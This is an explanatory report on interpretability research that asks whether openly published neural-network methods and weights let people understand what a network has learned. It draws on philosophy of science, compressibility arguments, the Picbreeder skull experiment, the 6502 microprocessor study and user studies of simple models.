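# Does making a neural network's methods transparent let us understand what it has learned?

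## What does it mean for a neural network to be transparent, and to be understood?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a predicted next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Image recognition, machine translation and chat assistants all use neural networks. Programmers write the code that carries out the arithmetic, but an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers it uses, adjusting them over many examples until the outputs improve. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

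Anyone with a copy of a trained network can inspect every number in it, record every intermediate result for any input, and change any of them to see what happens. Neuroscientists have no such access to a brain. Even so, the people who build large networks generally cannot say how a given one arrives at its outputs. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* likens their work to growing tomatoes: the gardener waters and weeds but does not design how the plant works. Interpretability research tries to explain what networks have learned, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch that works from their internal parts. How far the field has got depends partly on what people mean by "transparent" and "understood", and they use both words in several ways.

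### A network small enough to read

The basic vocabulary is easiest to learn on a network that fits in three lines. The task is exclusive-or, or XOR: given two inputs that are each 0 or 1, return 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and otherwise return 0. Ma (2025), in *XOR Problem & ReLU Networks*, goes through this textbook case because no linear model can solve it. If one plots the four possible inputs as the corners of a square, the two that should give 1 lie at opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the other two. The following network does solve it:

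h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The weights are the numbers in these lines that stay the same whatever the input. There are nine, counting the 1s and 0s that the notation leaves out: four on the connections from the inputs, two on the connections to the output, and a constant in each of the three sums. The values of h₁, h₂ and y are activations, which depend on the input. A layer is a group of units that the program computes at the same step, so h₁ and h₂ form one layer and y forms another. The max(0, …) operation replaces a negative sum with zero. Without it, the two layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and the network would be linear again.

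| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y | y with h₂ held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Training can find weights like these without anyone working them out or supplying a method for computing XOR. Suppose the weight from h₂ to the output were −1.5 instead of −2. With both inputs on, the output would be 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 instead of 0. Under the usual training rule, the program calculates how the squared error, here 0.25, changes with each weight, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. For this weight the slope is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, so a step of one tenth of the slope takes it from −1.5 to −1.6. If the other weights don't change, the output falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The program then repeats this over many examples.

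Even this small network has features and circuits. A feature is a pattern in the activations that represents one thing. Unit h₂ is active only when both inputs are on, so it represents the feature "both on". The combination h₁ − 2h₂ represents "exactly one on", which neither hidden unit represents alone. Such a combination is a direction in the two-dimensional space of hidden activations. Directions are important in large networks because single units there often respond to several unrelated concepts, as Barez and colleagues explain. A circuit is a connected set of parts that together carry out one behaviour. Here, h₂ and its connection to the output form a small circuit that cancels the count when it reaches two. An intervention deliberately changes an internal value. Holding h₂ at 0, an intervention called ablation, leaves three of the four outputs unchanged and changes the other from 0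 to 2, as expected if h₂ does the cancelling.

A large language model is a much bigger network that takes in text, cut into words or pieces of words known as tokens, and returns a probability for every possible next token. Most such models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds something to the list. Writing r for the list and leaving out a rescaling step, the rule is

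rₗ = rₗ₋₁ + Attn(rₗ₋₁) + MLP(r′ₗ)

where r′ₗ is the list after the attention part, Attn, has made its addition. Attention moves information from one token's list to another's. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a larger relative of the XOR network and works on each token separately. The full set of equations fills a page or two.

The weights take up much more space. Reading a billion of them at one per second would take a person nearly 32 years without breaks, or 95 years at eight hours a day. Large language models have billions or even trillions of weights, according to Quanta Magazine. Even after reading them all, the person would have only a long list of numbers, hardly any of which means anything apart from the others.

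### Kinds of transparency

A model can be opaque because its owner keeps it secret, or because it is too complicated for anyone to follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) calls both kinds black boxes and counts deep networks, which have many layers, as the complicated kind. Publishing a model ends the secrecy but doesn't make the model any less complicated, and complexity is the harder problem.

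Philosophers of science met this problem in computer simulation before neural networks became widespread. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. Which elements are relevant depends on the process; in a mathematical proof, they are the steps a given reader needs to accept the theorem. The process is essentially opaque to a person who could never know all of these elements, given the kind of being they are. Opacity is therefore relative to the knower, so a network might be opaque to every human but not to some other kind of being. The definition is also strict, since not knowing even one relevant element makes a process opaque. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, defends a graded notion instead.

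Humphreys borrows an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg. Someone who could track every molecule in a glass of water would have only "a mountain of computer tape", and would still have to find the turbulence and temperature in it. A researcher with full access to a network's weights and activations is in much the same position.

Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if we could slow it down enough for a human to examine each step. Creel later objected, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, that the examination might take longer than a human life, and that someone who finished it might still not see how the steps work together. Creel instead divides transparency into three kinds, according to what a person knows. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a program carries out, that is, the high-level rules that lead from input to output.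 Structural transparency means knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency means knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine.

A system can have any one of these without the others. Climate modellers add local fixes with no theoretical motive, and over time they can stop understanding the overall algorithm even though every line of code remains readable. Cosmologists knew what they wanted two standard software packages to compute, but still found coding errors when they compared the results. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the hardware of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its data, which nobody would discover by reading the program.

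Creel notes in a footnote that machine learning involves at least two algorithms, one that does the learning and one that the learning produces. A person may know the learning algorithm exactly and have no idea what the learned one is. Creel therefore concludes that deep networks lack functional transparency. An observer could trace how thousands of units respond to an image and still not know why the network classified it correctly, or how much each unit contributed.

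Computer scientists more often divide transparency into three kinds, following Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and weights in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The third kind, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but there is no such guarantee for modern deep learning. Lipton does not attribute these properties to whole families of models, since a deep decision tree, or a linear model with many inputs, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Parts that look meaningful can also mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model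 also includes indicators of old age or weak immunity.

The terms are still in use, but the meaning of one has changed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) follows Lipton's scheme but calls a model algorithmically transparent when the mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. Any network with published weights meets that definition, although modern deep networks don't meet Lipton's. This report will use "transparency of method" to mean something weaker than Lipton's definition, namely that the system's design, learning rule and basic operations are open and known.

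Olmo 3, a language model that the research institute Ai2 released in November 2025, shows how these verdicts apply in practice. Ai2 (2025) describes an "entirely transparent pipeline from data to deployment", with models of 7 billion and 32 billion weights and a training dataset of 5.9 trillion tokens, released in full. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, the release also includes the code, training logs, a technical report and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), so it is hard to think of much else that a developer could publish.

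| Form of transparency | Does Olmo 3 have it? |
|---|---|
| Functional, for the learning algorithm | Yes. The training code and report set it out. |
| Functional, for the learned algorithm | No. Nobody can state the rules that lead from a text to the next token. |
| Structural | In part. Anyone can read the code, but not how the weights realise the learned algorithm. |
| Run | Largely. The data and logs are public and users can record activations, though a hardware fault might escape notice. |
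| Simulatability | No. At one weight per second, a single pass through the larger model takes about 1,000 years. |
| Decomposability | No. Most weights and many units have no intuitive meaning of their own. |
| Algorithmic, as a guarantee about training | No. |
| Algorithmic, as an open path from input to output | Yes. |

Olmo 3 does well on questions about what its developers did, but poorly on questions about what training produced. Publishing the training data does little to change this, at least for an unaided reader, who would need about 187,000 years to read 5.9 trillion tokens at one per second.

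Whether the model is essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense is less clear, because it depends on what a person has to know to understand the computation. If every multiplication counts as a relevant element, no human will ever know them all, but the opacity might be temporary if a few pages of high-level rules would capture what matters.

### Four tests of understanding

Understanding is hard to define but somewhat easier to test for, by asking what someone who understands should be able to do. Four abilities seem to matter most for understanding a neural network.

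Someone who understands a network should be able to predict its behaviour in new conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish an explanation's accuracy, the probability it assigns to the data it was built on, from its fruitfulness, the probability it assigns to later data. In the XOR task, for example, a rival network that computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁) matches the original on all four standard inputs. But given the inputs 0.5 and 0.5, the original returns 1 and the rival returns 0. Someone who knows only that a network "computes XOR" can't predict which output it will give for those inputs.

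An account should also be shorter than the computation it describes. A complete printout of the weights predicts the network's outputs perfectly, since one can run it, but it doesn't help a reader understand the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in them. They also warn that simplicity can be measured by the number of entities an explanation posits, its length in bits, or the length of the shortest program that could generate it, and that these measures may rank the same explanations differently. For the XOR network, the rule "count the inputs that are on, and cancel the count if it reaches two" replaces nine weights. Whether every learned computation has such a short account is a separate and contested question.

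The ability to repair or rebuild is more of an engineer's criterion. Changing the −2 to −1 makes the XOR network return 1 when at least one input is on, and anyone who has followed the account above can see why. In large networks, the results of this test are harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues note that locating a mechanism and confirming it causally does not automatically give control over the behaviour, in part because other components may compensate for a change. Conversely, Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have sometimes altered a model's knowledge of a concept by editing one part of the model, despite strong evidence that the concept sits in another. A failed repair therefore does not refute an explanation outright, and a successful one supports it less than it seems to.

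Two papers set different standards for answering why-questions. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts the formula "explaining why by explaining how", which means answering the question by identifying the mechanism that produced the event. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) draws on philosophy, cognitive science and the social sciences for its standard, which requires an answer to be contrastive (why this outcome and not that one), selective (a few causes, not all of them) and open to questions from the person who asked. An answer that meets both standards is that the XOR network returns 0 rather than 1 when both inputs are on because h₂ is active and cancels the count. A complete trace of the arithmetic would give an applicant rejected by a bank's network the full mechanism, but it would be useless as an answer.

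An explanation can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a table of the correct outputs for the four XOR inputs predicts those cases perfectly but doesn't help anyone repair the network or predict its output for other inputs.

### Levels of analysis, and what connects them

The tests do not settle what terms an explanation should use. The neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that one has to understand any information-processing device at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the device does and why. A cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect from a bill. They expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that the order of the goods makes no difference, that paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and that a refund cancels a purchase. These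 conditions are enough to define addition. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the device does it, for instance by using decimal digits, starting from the right and carrying. The implementation level covers the physical parts, which may be entirely different in a cash register and a child with a pencil even if both follow the same algorithm.

Each of Marr's levels describes the XOR network differently. The table of correct outputs belongs to the computational level, "count and cancel" to the algorithmic level, and the nine weights to the implementation level. The rival network, which takes differences instead of counting, matches the original only at the computational level. Creel acknowledges drawing on Marr's scheme. Functional transparency resembles the algorithmic level, and run transparency resembles the implementation level.

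*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) applies the levels to grammar in language models. A claim at the computational level is that a model can complete sentences grammatically. A claim at the algorithmic level is that the model finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, and then picks the matching verb. A claim at the implementation level is that a certain set of neurons encodes grammatical number. Evidence for one of these claims need not be evidence for the others.

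The computational level alone can be enough to predict how a model will behave. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a prediction based only on the fact that language models are trained to predict the next token. It was that models should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where commonness ought to be irrelevant. When GPT-4 was asked how many letters a list contained, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if it was 29. The analysis passes the prediction test, but it doesn't explain how GPT-4 counts.

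Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled but still had to be connected. He compared them to descriptions of a gas in a bottle, where temperature and pressure have their own laws and the scientific work lies in showing that those laws are consistent with the motion of the particles. He thought full understanding requires explanations at different levels that are "linked, at least in principle, into a cohesive whole", even if nobody can trace the link in every detail.

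For large neural networks, most of that link is missing. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning (2026)* expects a quantitative mechanics of learning, but concedes that it will be too low-level to answer questions of meaning on its own. Researchers who start from meaningful features face the same gap. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that better tools for observation have made the gap between seeing a feature and understanding a computation larger and more subtle. To close it, they say, a researcher must ask whether the neuron, feature or circuit under study is the right object, whether the network uses the information detected in it, what role it plays, how the roles of different parts fit together, and what stays constant across conditions and networks. How the researcher takes the measurements affects every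 answer.

The term "interpretive bridge" has no standard definition. As a working definition, it is a stated mapping from low-level quantities to the terms of a high-level explanation, together with tests of whether the explanation holds in the network, because a mapping without tests only labels the quantities.

In the XOR network, h₁ maps to the number of inputs that are on, and h₂ maps to whether both are on. The ablation in the table is one test of this mapping. Another is to force h₂ to 1 when only one input is on. If h₂ cancels the count, the output should drop from 1 to −1, and it does. Researchers have more formal versions of these tests for larger networks.

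Tests of this kind check an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what the network does, rather than another computation with similar outputs. "Compare the two inputs and report any difference" gives the right answer on all four standard inputs, but it is faithful only to the rival network. A bridge can also be faithful in what it describes and still leave out part of the computation, which is called its remainder. Here the remainder is what the network does with fractional inputs. When both inputs are 0.5, h₁ is 1, although it makes little sense to say that one input is on.

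## Does knowing how a network was trained explain what it learned?

Creel's footnote separated the algorithm that does the learning from the one that learning produces. Anyone can read the learning algorithm of an openly published network, but Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that, for practical purposes, the learned algorithm does not follow from it. They also argue that a trained network may have no description short enough for people to grasp.

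### The argument from compressibility

A program that defines and trains an object-recognition network takes fewer than 100 lines. Students who learn such programs in courses can adapt them to solve other problems, which is good evidence that they understand the programs. But training produces millions of weights, and nobody can explain how the network uses them to distinguish a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic.

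Lillicrap and Kording explain the difference by the length of the description each requires. They say people have so far understood only systems that can be described compactly. A network trained on a complicated task probably can't be, because most of the information in it comes from the world, and much of that information can't be compressed. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns and children often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. These facts don't follow from any general principle, so a system that uses them has to store them. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object and know many such facts about each. The training code can be short because it refers to a dataset instead of containing these facts.

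Tic-tac-toe and Go differ in how compressible good play is. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows just three rules can't lose. For Go, nobody knows a compact way to judge a position. Counting only plausible games, with 800 moves and 100 options at each, there are 10¹⁶⁰⁰, and a rule that excluded half would still leave 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. Any short list of rules leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. Similarly, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the smaller versions were no easier to interpret.

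On this account, we lack an "intermediate language" between the training code and the weights. Lillicrap and Kording propose a demanding test for one, which is that a programmer should be able to use it to write high-level code that builds a strong Go or image network without training. "Count and cancel" passes this test for XOR, since a person can use it to write down the nine weights. They knew of nothing similar for Go. They also doubt the comparison with a gas, which Marr used to show how levels of description can connect. Gas atoms are interchangeable and keep traces of past events only briefly, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of events since birth. The weights of a trained network are not interchangeable either.

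They leave open whether the obstacle is permanent. Someone may eventually understand a network trained on ImageNet, or prove that nobody can.

### Complicated facts and complicated consequences

The number of possible games is weak evidence that Go has no simple rule for good play. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. With large enough heaps, Nim has more possible games than Go, but one rule still gives perfect play, which is to leave an even number of 1s in every column when the heap sizes are written in binary. People have tried for centuries to put good Go play into books, with limited success, which suggests that Go has no such rule.

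Go has a short recipe for perfect play, which is to follow every continuation to the end of the game and choose the move with the best guaranteed result. The program would fit on a page, but no computer could finish running it. So the claim that Go doesn't compress must mean that it has no short description anyone could use in a reasonable time.

AlphaZero bears on the claim that the complexity comes from the world. This DeepMind program learned board games by playing against itself, without any human games to imitate. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rules of the game and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, yet the resulting network is large and plays at a superhuman level. The usual measure of an object's complexity, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. AlphaZero's weights have very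 little complexity by that measure, because the training program outputs them, given the random numbers it used. The paper proposes a different measure, epiplexity, for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Information in this sense depends on the observer, much as opacity does for Humphreys, and computation can create it.

A trained network can therefore be complicated for either of two reasons. It may have learned things that are not in the training code, such as facts about balloons. Or it may have learned something like good Go strategy, which is in some sense already contained in the rules but takes more computation to work out than a person could follow. In both cases, a complete description of the training, including the data and random numbers, determines the weights. But someone still has to run the training to get the weights, and the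 weights alone don't explain what the network learned.

### What incompressibility leaves open

Even if a whole network has no short description, its individual behaviours might. A telephone directory of a million unrelated numbers can't be shortened much, but one sentence is enough to explain how to use it or to give any single entry. Similarly, a complete account of a network might consist of ten million separate accounts of 100 words each, or a billion words in total. Lillicrap and Kording allow for something like this. They think a simplified model of human eye movements could be useful for prediction, and they consider the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head moves simple enough to model well.

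A reader can understand each entry in the directory separately because the entries don't interact. If each weight in a network takes part in thousands of behaviours, a short account of one behaviour may have to ignore many small influences from the others, and these could add up. The compressibility argument sets a minimum for the total length of the accounts, but researchers have to examine the network itself to find out whether it divides into pieces they can describe separately.

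### Does building something mean understanding it?

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, reject the idea that networks are mysterious. Because people designed and built the mechanism, they know how it is put together, what it is for, and which function from inputs to outputs it is supposed to approximate. Pendulums and databases also behave in ways that nobody can predict or control, yet experts understand them. Guest and colleagues think talk of black boxes helps to sell artificial intelligence by mystifying it.

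They are right that unpredictable behaviour doesn't prove ignorance of the mechanism, and that gaps in knowledge are no evidence of anything mind-like. But the knowledge they list isn't enough to determine which algorithm a network has learned. For example, one of the two XOR networks from the previous section counts the inputs and the other compares them, even though the networks share a design, a purpose and four training examples. Both have zero error on those examples, so the usual training rule would leave either set of weights unchanged.

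In Marr's terms, Guest and colleagues describe the computational and implementation levels but leave out the algorithmic level between them. This omission is more serious for larger networks. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), a single artificial neuron does nothing surprising, but it is no longer practical to predict from individual neurons which abilities will appear as a model grows.

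### Transparency by design

If training produces unreadable networks, one could try to build AI another way. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, summarises a common view at the time that logic-based methods are typically more transparent than statistical ones. A logic-based system stores its knowledge as statements with precise meanings, usually written by hand. An inspector can check whether the statements contradict each other. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a system meets its specification, and they have done so for at least parts of flight control systems and pacemakers.

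MIRI cautioned that although 200 logical rules may be easier to follow than a probabilistic network of 200 nodes, it is much less clear that 100,000 rules are easier to follow than 100,000 nodes. Cyc, the largest attempt to write common sense in logic, was far larger than that. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984, and according to *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025), it grew to about 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years. At one assertion per second, a person could read them all in just under three years of eight-hour days, and unlike a network's weights, each was meant to have a readable meaning. But the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came, and Cyc lacked the abilities that make large neural networks worth explaining.

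Some of the apparent readability of such systems also comes from their labels. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a 2022 essay, uses the example of a small causal model in which the season affects rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make a pavement wet and then slippery. The mathematics would be the same if random strings replaced the words "rain" and "sprinkler", but a reader would then have to work out what each node stood for, as with an unlabelled neuron. This point is fair for models that learn their own nodes but weaker for handwritten rules, where the label records what the author meant and helped the author choose the rule. In the terms of this report, a label is an interpretive bridge that has not been tested. A commenter on the essay adds that size matters too, since five unlabelled parameters are easier to interpret than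 5,000, though a trillion are hardly easier than a quadrillion.

A person can follow any single decision made by a decision tree without being able to understand the whole tree. The tree sorts each input through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a loan applicant earns more than a certain amount. A tree 20 tests deep can contain more than a million tests, but any one applicant passes through only 20 of them and could read that path in a minute. Nobody could read the full tree and state the bank's lending policy. Simple chess programs have the opposite problem. They look a fixed number of moves ahead, assume that the opponent always makes the best reply, and choose the move with the best guaranteed score. This method can be described in a page, but fully explaining a single move may require comparing a million positions.

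### The substrate and what arises on it

Few people now hope to write every fact, such as "balloons are often red", into the source code by hand, which would produce another Cyc, the hand-built database of common-sense knowledge. Code that leaves those facts out has to define a learning algorithm, and neural networks already have a short, readable one. The remaining hope is for a better learning algorithm that stores its results in a format people know in advance, perhaps with beliefs in one module and goals in another.

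Critics of this hope say that it confuses understanding an underlying system with understanding what arises from it. Conway's Game of Life, for example, has only two rules, which apply to a grid of live and dead squares. A live square stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead square becomes live if exactly three are. Yet certain groups of five live squares, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid, and other groups collide with them in regular ways. Someone who has memorised the rules still has to discover these patterns. Finzi and colleagues note that an observer with unlimited computing power could just run the rules, whereas a limited observer does better to learn the kinds of object and how they behave.

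The critics conclude that a system with a fixed, well-understood structure will either achieve very little or do its impressive work in ways its builders don't understand. This seems too strong, because a well-chosen structure might make it much easier to work out what the system has learned, even if the structure alone doesn't reveal it. Knowing the rules of Conway's Game of Life lets one check any claim about gliders in seconds, and knowing which module held a system's goals would at least tell an investigator where to look.

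A more pessimistic argument holds that the better a learner gets, the harder it is to understand what it has learned. A short algorithm learns, and perhaps rewrites itself, until it has exploited every regularity it can find. What it has stored then has no pattern left to compress, so it looks like noise to an outsider. Part of this argument has mathematical support. Shane Legg proved in 2006 that a program able to learn every computable sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be at least roughly that complex. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can build a sequence by always writing the opposite of its prediction. The program is wrong every time, yet generating the sequence takes only that program and a few extra lines. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence barely more complex than itself.

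Legg's theorem limits how short a general predictor can be, but a system can be long and still legible. Readers could make sense of Cyc's entries even though it was enormous. Today's networks are also not close to fully compressed. If researchers can reduce a network with millions of weights to 100,000 adjustable numbers, the original was quite redundant, and some of that redundancy may take the form of patterns that people can recognise.

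### Is the domain to blame, or the training?

The 2023 essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that neural networks are hard to interpret because of the domain they have to model, and that critics are wrong to blame the matrices, the large grids of numbers that hold a network's weights. People can write about anything that exists, might exist or could not exist, so any model that predicted all human text as well as GPT-4 would need to represent a vast amount and would be hard to interpret whatever its components. Matrices may even be the easiest available option to interpret. Networks closer to biology, whose units fire at separate times, would be harder to follow, and on some analogue hardware even measuring the strength of a connection could take a lot of work.

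In support, the essay cites small networks that researchers have reverse-engineered. These use the same kind of matrices on simpler tasks, although researchers have not been able to explain some other tiny networks. A direct test would require a very different kind of model that predicted text equally well.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, kept the domain fixed and varied how the network was produced. They used small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so running one on every pixel draws a picture. Each internal unit also produces a value for every pixel, so a researcher can display everything the unit does as an image.

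One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15. An evolutionary algorithm then bred new networks from the ones that had produced those pictures. Nobody set a target, and one line of breeding produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into regular layers without changing its computation. They then trained a second network with the same layered design, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by the conventional method. The two networks' pictures were effectively identical.

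The two networks differed internally. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. Changing certain single weights in the evolved network made the mouth open wider or one eye wink, whereas every such change in the trained network distorted the picture meaninglessly. Order might still have been present in combinations of units, so Kumar and colleagues also looked at the activations along other directions and changed many weights at once, but the trained network still looked disorganised.

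The domain alone can't determine how readable a network is, since these two should then have been about equally readable. The result is hard to extend to language models, because the paper analyses only three pictures and people had guided the evolution of each. It suggests that a domain sets a minimum length for a full explanation, and that training can produce a network that needs a much longer one. If so, better training might make networks easier to explain, and some researchers already train networks to use few connections for this reason.

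### What knowledge of training is good for

Lillicrap and Kording also claim that, for anyone who wants to change a system, knowing its learning rule, architecture and objective is far more useful than having its weights. This is right for large changes, because the same recipe with different data produces a network for a different task. The claim looks less secure for small changes than it did in 2019. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* lists a language model that researchers altered so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and a maze-solving network that they redirected towards new goals by changing a single activation. They could not have used the training recipe to work out which number to change.

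Knowing how a network was trained also lets us make some accurate predictions, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* collects several. The best known is that, within a family of networks, the loss on new data (a measure of average error) falls as a power of the computing used, the amount of training data and the size of the network. If the loss fell as computing to the power −0.05, for example, ten times the computing would cut it by about 11%. No current theory can reliably derive these exponents from the network's design and the dataset, so researchers must measure them on networks they have already trained.

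Another prediction needs only the step size. In the XOR example, a step of 0.1 times the slope reduced the output error from 0.5 to 0.4. In general, a step of η times the slope multiplies that error by 1 − 2η, because the curvature of the squared error along that weight is 2. If η is greater than 1, each step overshoots by more than the last and the error grows. This limit of 1 is 2 divided by the curvature. In a large network, the curvature changes as the weights move. When each step uses the whole dataset, the largest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. Someone who knows only that η is 0.02 can predict that the largest curvature will settle near 100, and theorists can explain much of why it stops there.

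Scaling up a network's output before training tends to leave its internal features close to their random starting values, while scaling it down makes them adapt to the data. Someone who knows the scale can therefore predict whether the network will learn new features, but not what those features will represent.

Particular behaviours are even harder to explain from how a network was trained. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it answered 9 in all three trials. For 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 in all three. They take this as a sign that the model used different procedures for the same sum. Six trials are weak evidence for that, and the answers alone don't show which procedure the model used. But neither scaling laws nor the training code would have led anyone to expect errors with birds and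 not with stationery.

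## Does access to every part of a system produce understanding of it?

Knowing how a network was trained leaves much of its behaviour unexplained, so the obvious next step is to look inside the trained network. But it is hard to judge how much full access helps us understand a system when nobody knows the correct explanation. Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to a computer chip that engineers already understood.

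### A chip with no secrets

The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. An earlier team had stripped off its casing, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or electrical switches, connect. The team used this wiring map to build a simulator accurate enough to run the original games. The simulator gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second, and an experimenter can change any of these values.

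We also know what a good explanation of the chip looks like, because undergraduates learn it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. Then it fetches the next instruction. The part that adds is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors.

Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. In the equivalent of a brain lesion study, they jammed each transistor in the "on" position, one at a time, and checked whether the system could still draw the first frame of each game. When jammed, 1,560 transistors each stopped all three games from starting, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. The rest, about 1,565, made no difference.

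Transistors do simple jobs such as adding bits, and the rules of Donkey Kong are in the program that the chip reads from memory. Jamming a transistor might stop Donkey Kong and not another game just because only Donkey Kong uses a certain instruction while starting up, so the result doesn't show that the transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. The ablation of h₂ in the XOR network was easier to interpret because we already had a hypothesis about what h₂ did and knew which output should change.

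The other methods gave a mixture of true, false and unhelpful results.

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several "types" | All the transistors are physically alike, though some groups share a real role, such as storing data |
| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors that track brightness closely | The five examples have no direct connection with brightness |
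| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether activity in one region helps predict later activity in another | Several real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | The accumulator also affects the registers, which the method missed in Pitfall |
| Summarise all the activity as six patterns | Patterns that match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real but say little about how the chip processes information |

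None of this led to the textbook account of how a processor fetches instructions, decodes them and adds numbers. The simulator reproduces the chip's behaviour almost perfectly, so it would pass any test of prediction, but its builders could have copied the wiring without knowing what an adder was.

The study is a limited guide to neural networks. The recordings covered only the start of each game, and Jonas and Kording call their use of the methods naïve. They think lesions would have been far more informative if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running. If it had only been adding, the transistors that mattered would mostly have been the ones involved in adding. Knowing that processors contain adders would also have helped, since one could then look for them. Interpretability researchers can choose a network's inputs, and often do so to isolate one behaviour. The result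 is therefore stronger evidence against collecting data without a hypothesis than against experiments in general.

In other respects the chip was an easy case. A small team designed it in separate modules, with one kind of component and no randomness. A trained network is much larger. It may also have no separate modules, like the network that Kumar and colleagues trained to draw a skull.

### People who can see the whole formula

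Some models are small enough to show in full to anyone who uses them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether this helps. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with the aid of a model. The simplest version of the model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

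Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. Some had a model with these two features, and others had one with eight. All of them saw the same details and predictions for the same apartments, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. They could simulate the model, in Lipton's sense, yet they followed its advice no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model as a black box. Following it more closely would have helped them, because on ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the people using it. Those who saw all eight weights were worst at guessing its predictions, behind even those who saw no weights, apparently because eight numbers were too many to take in.

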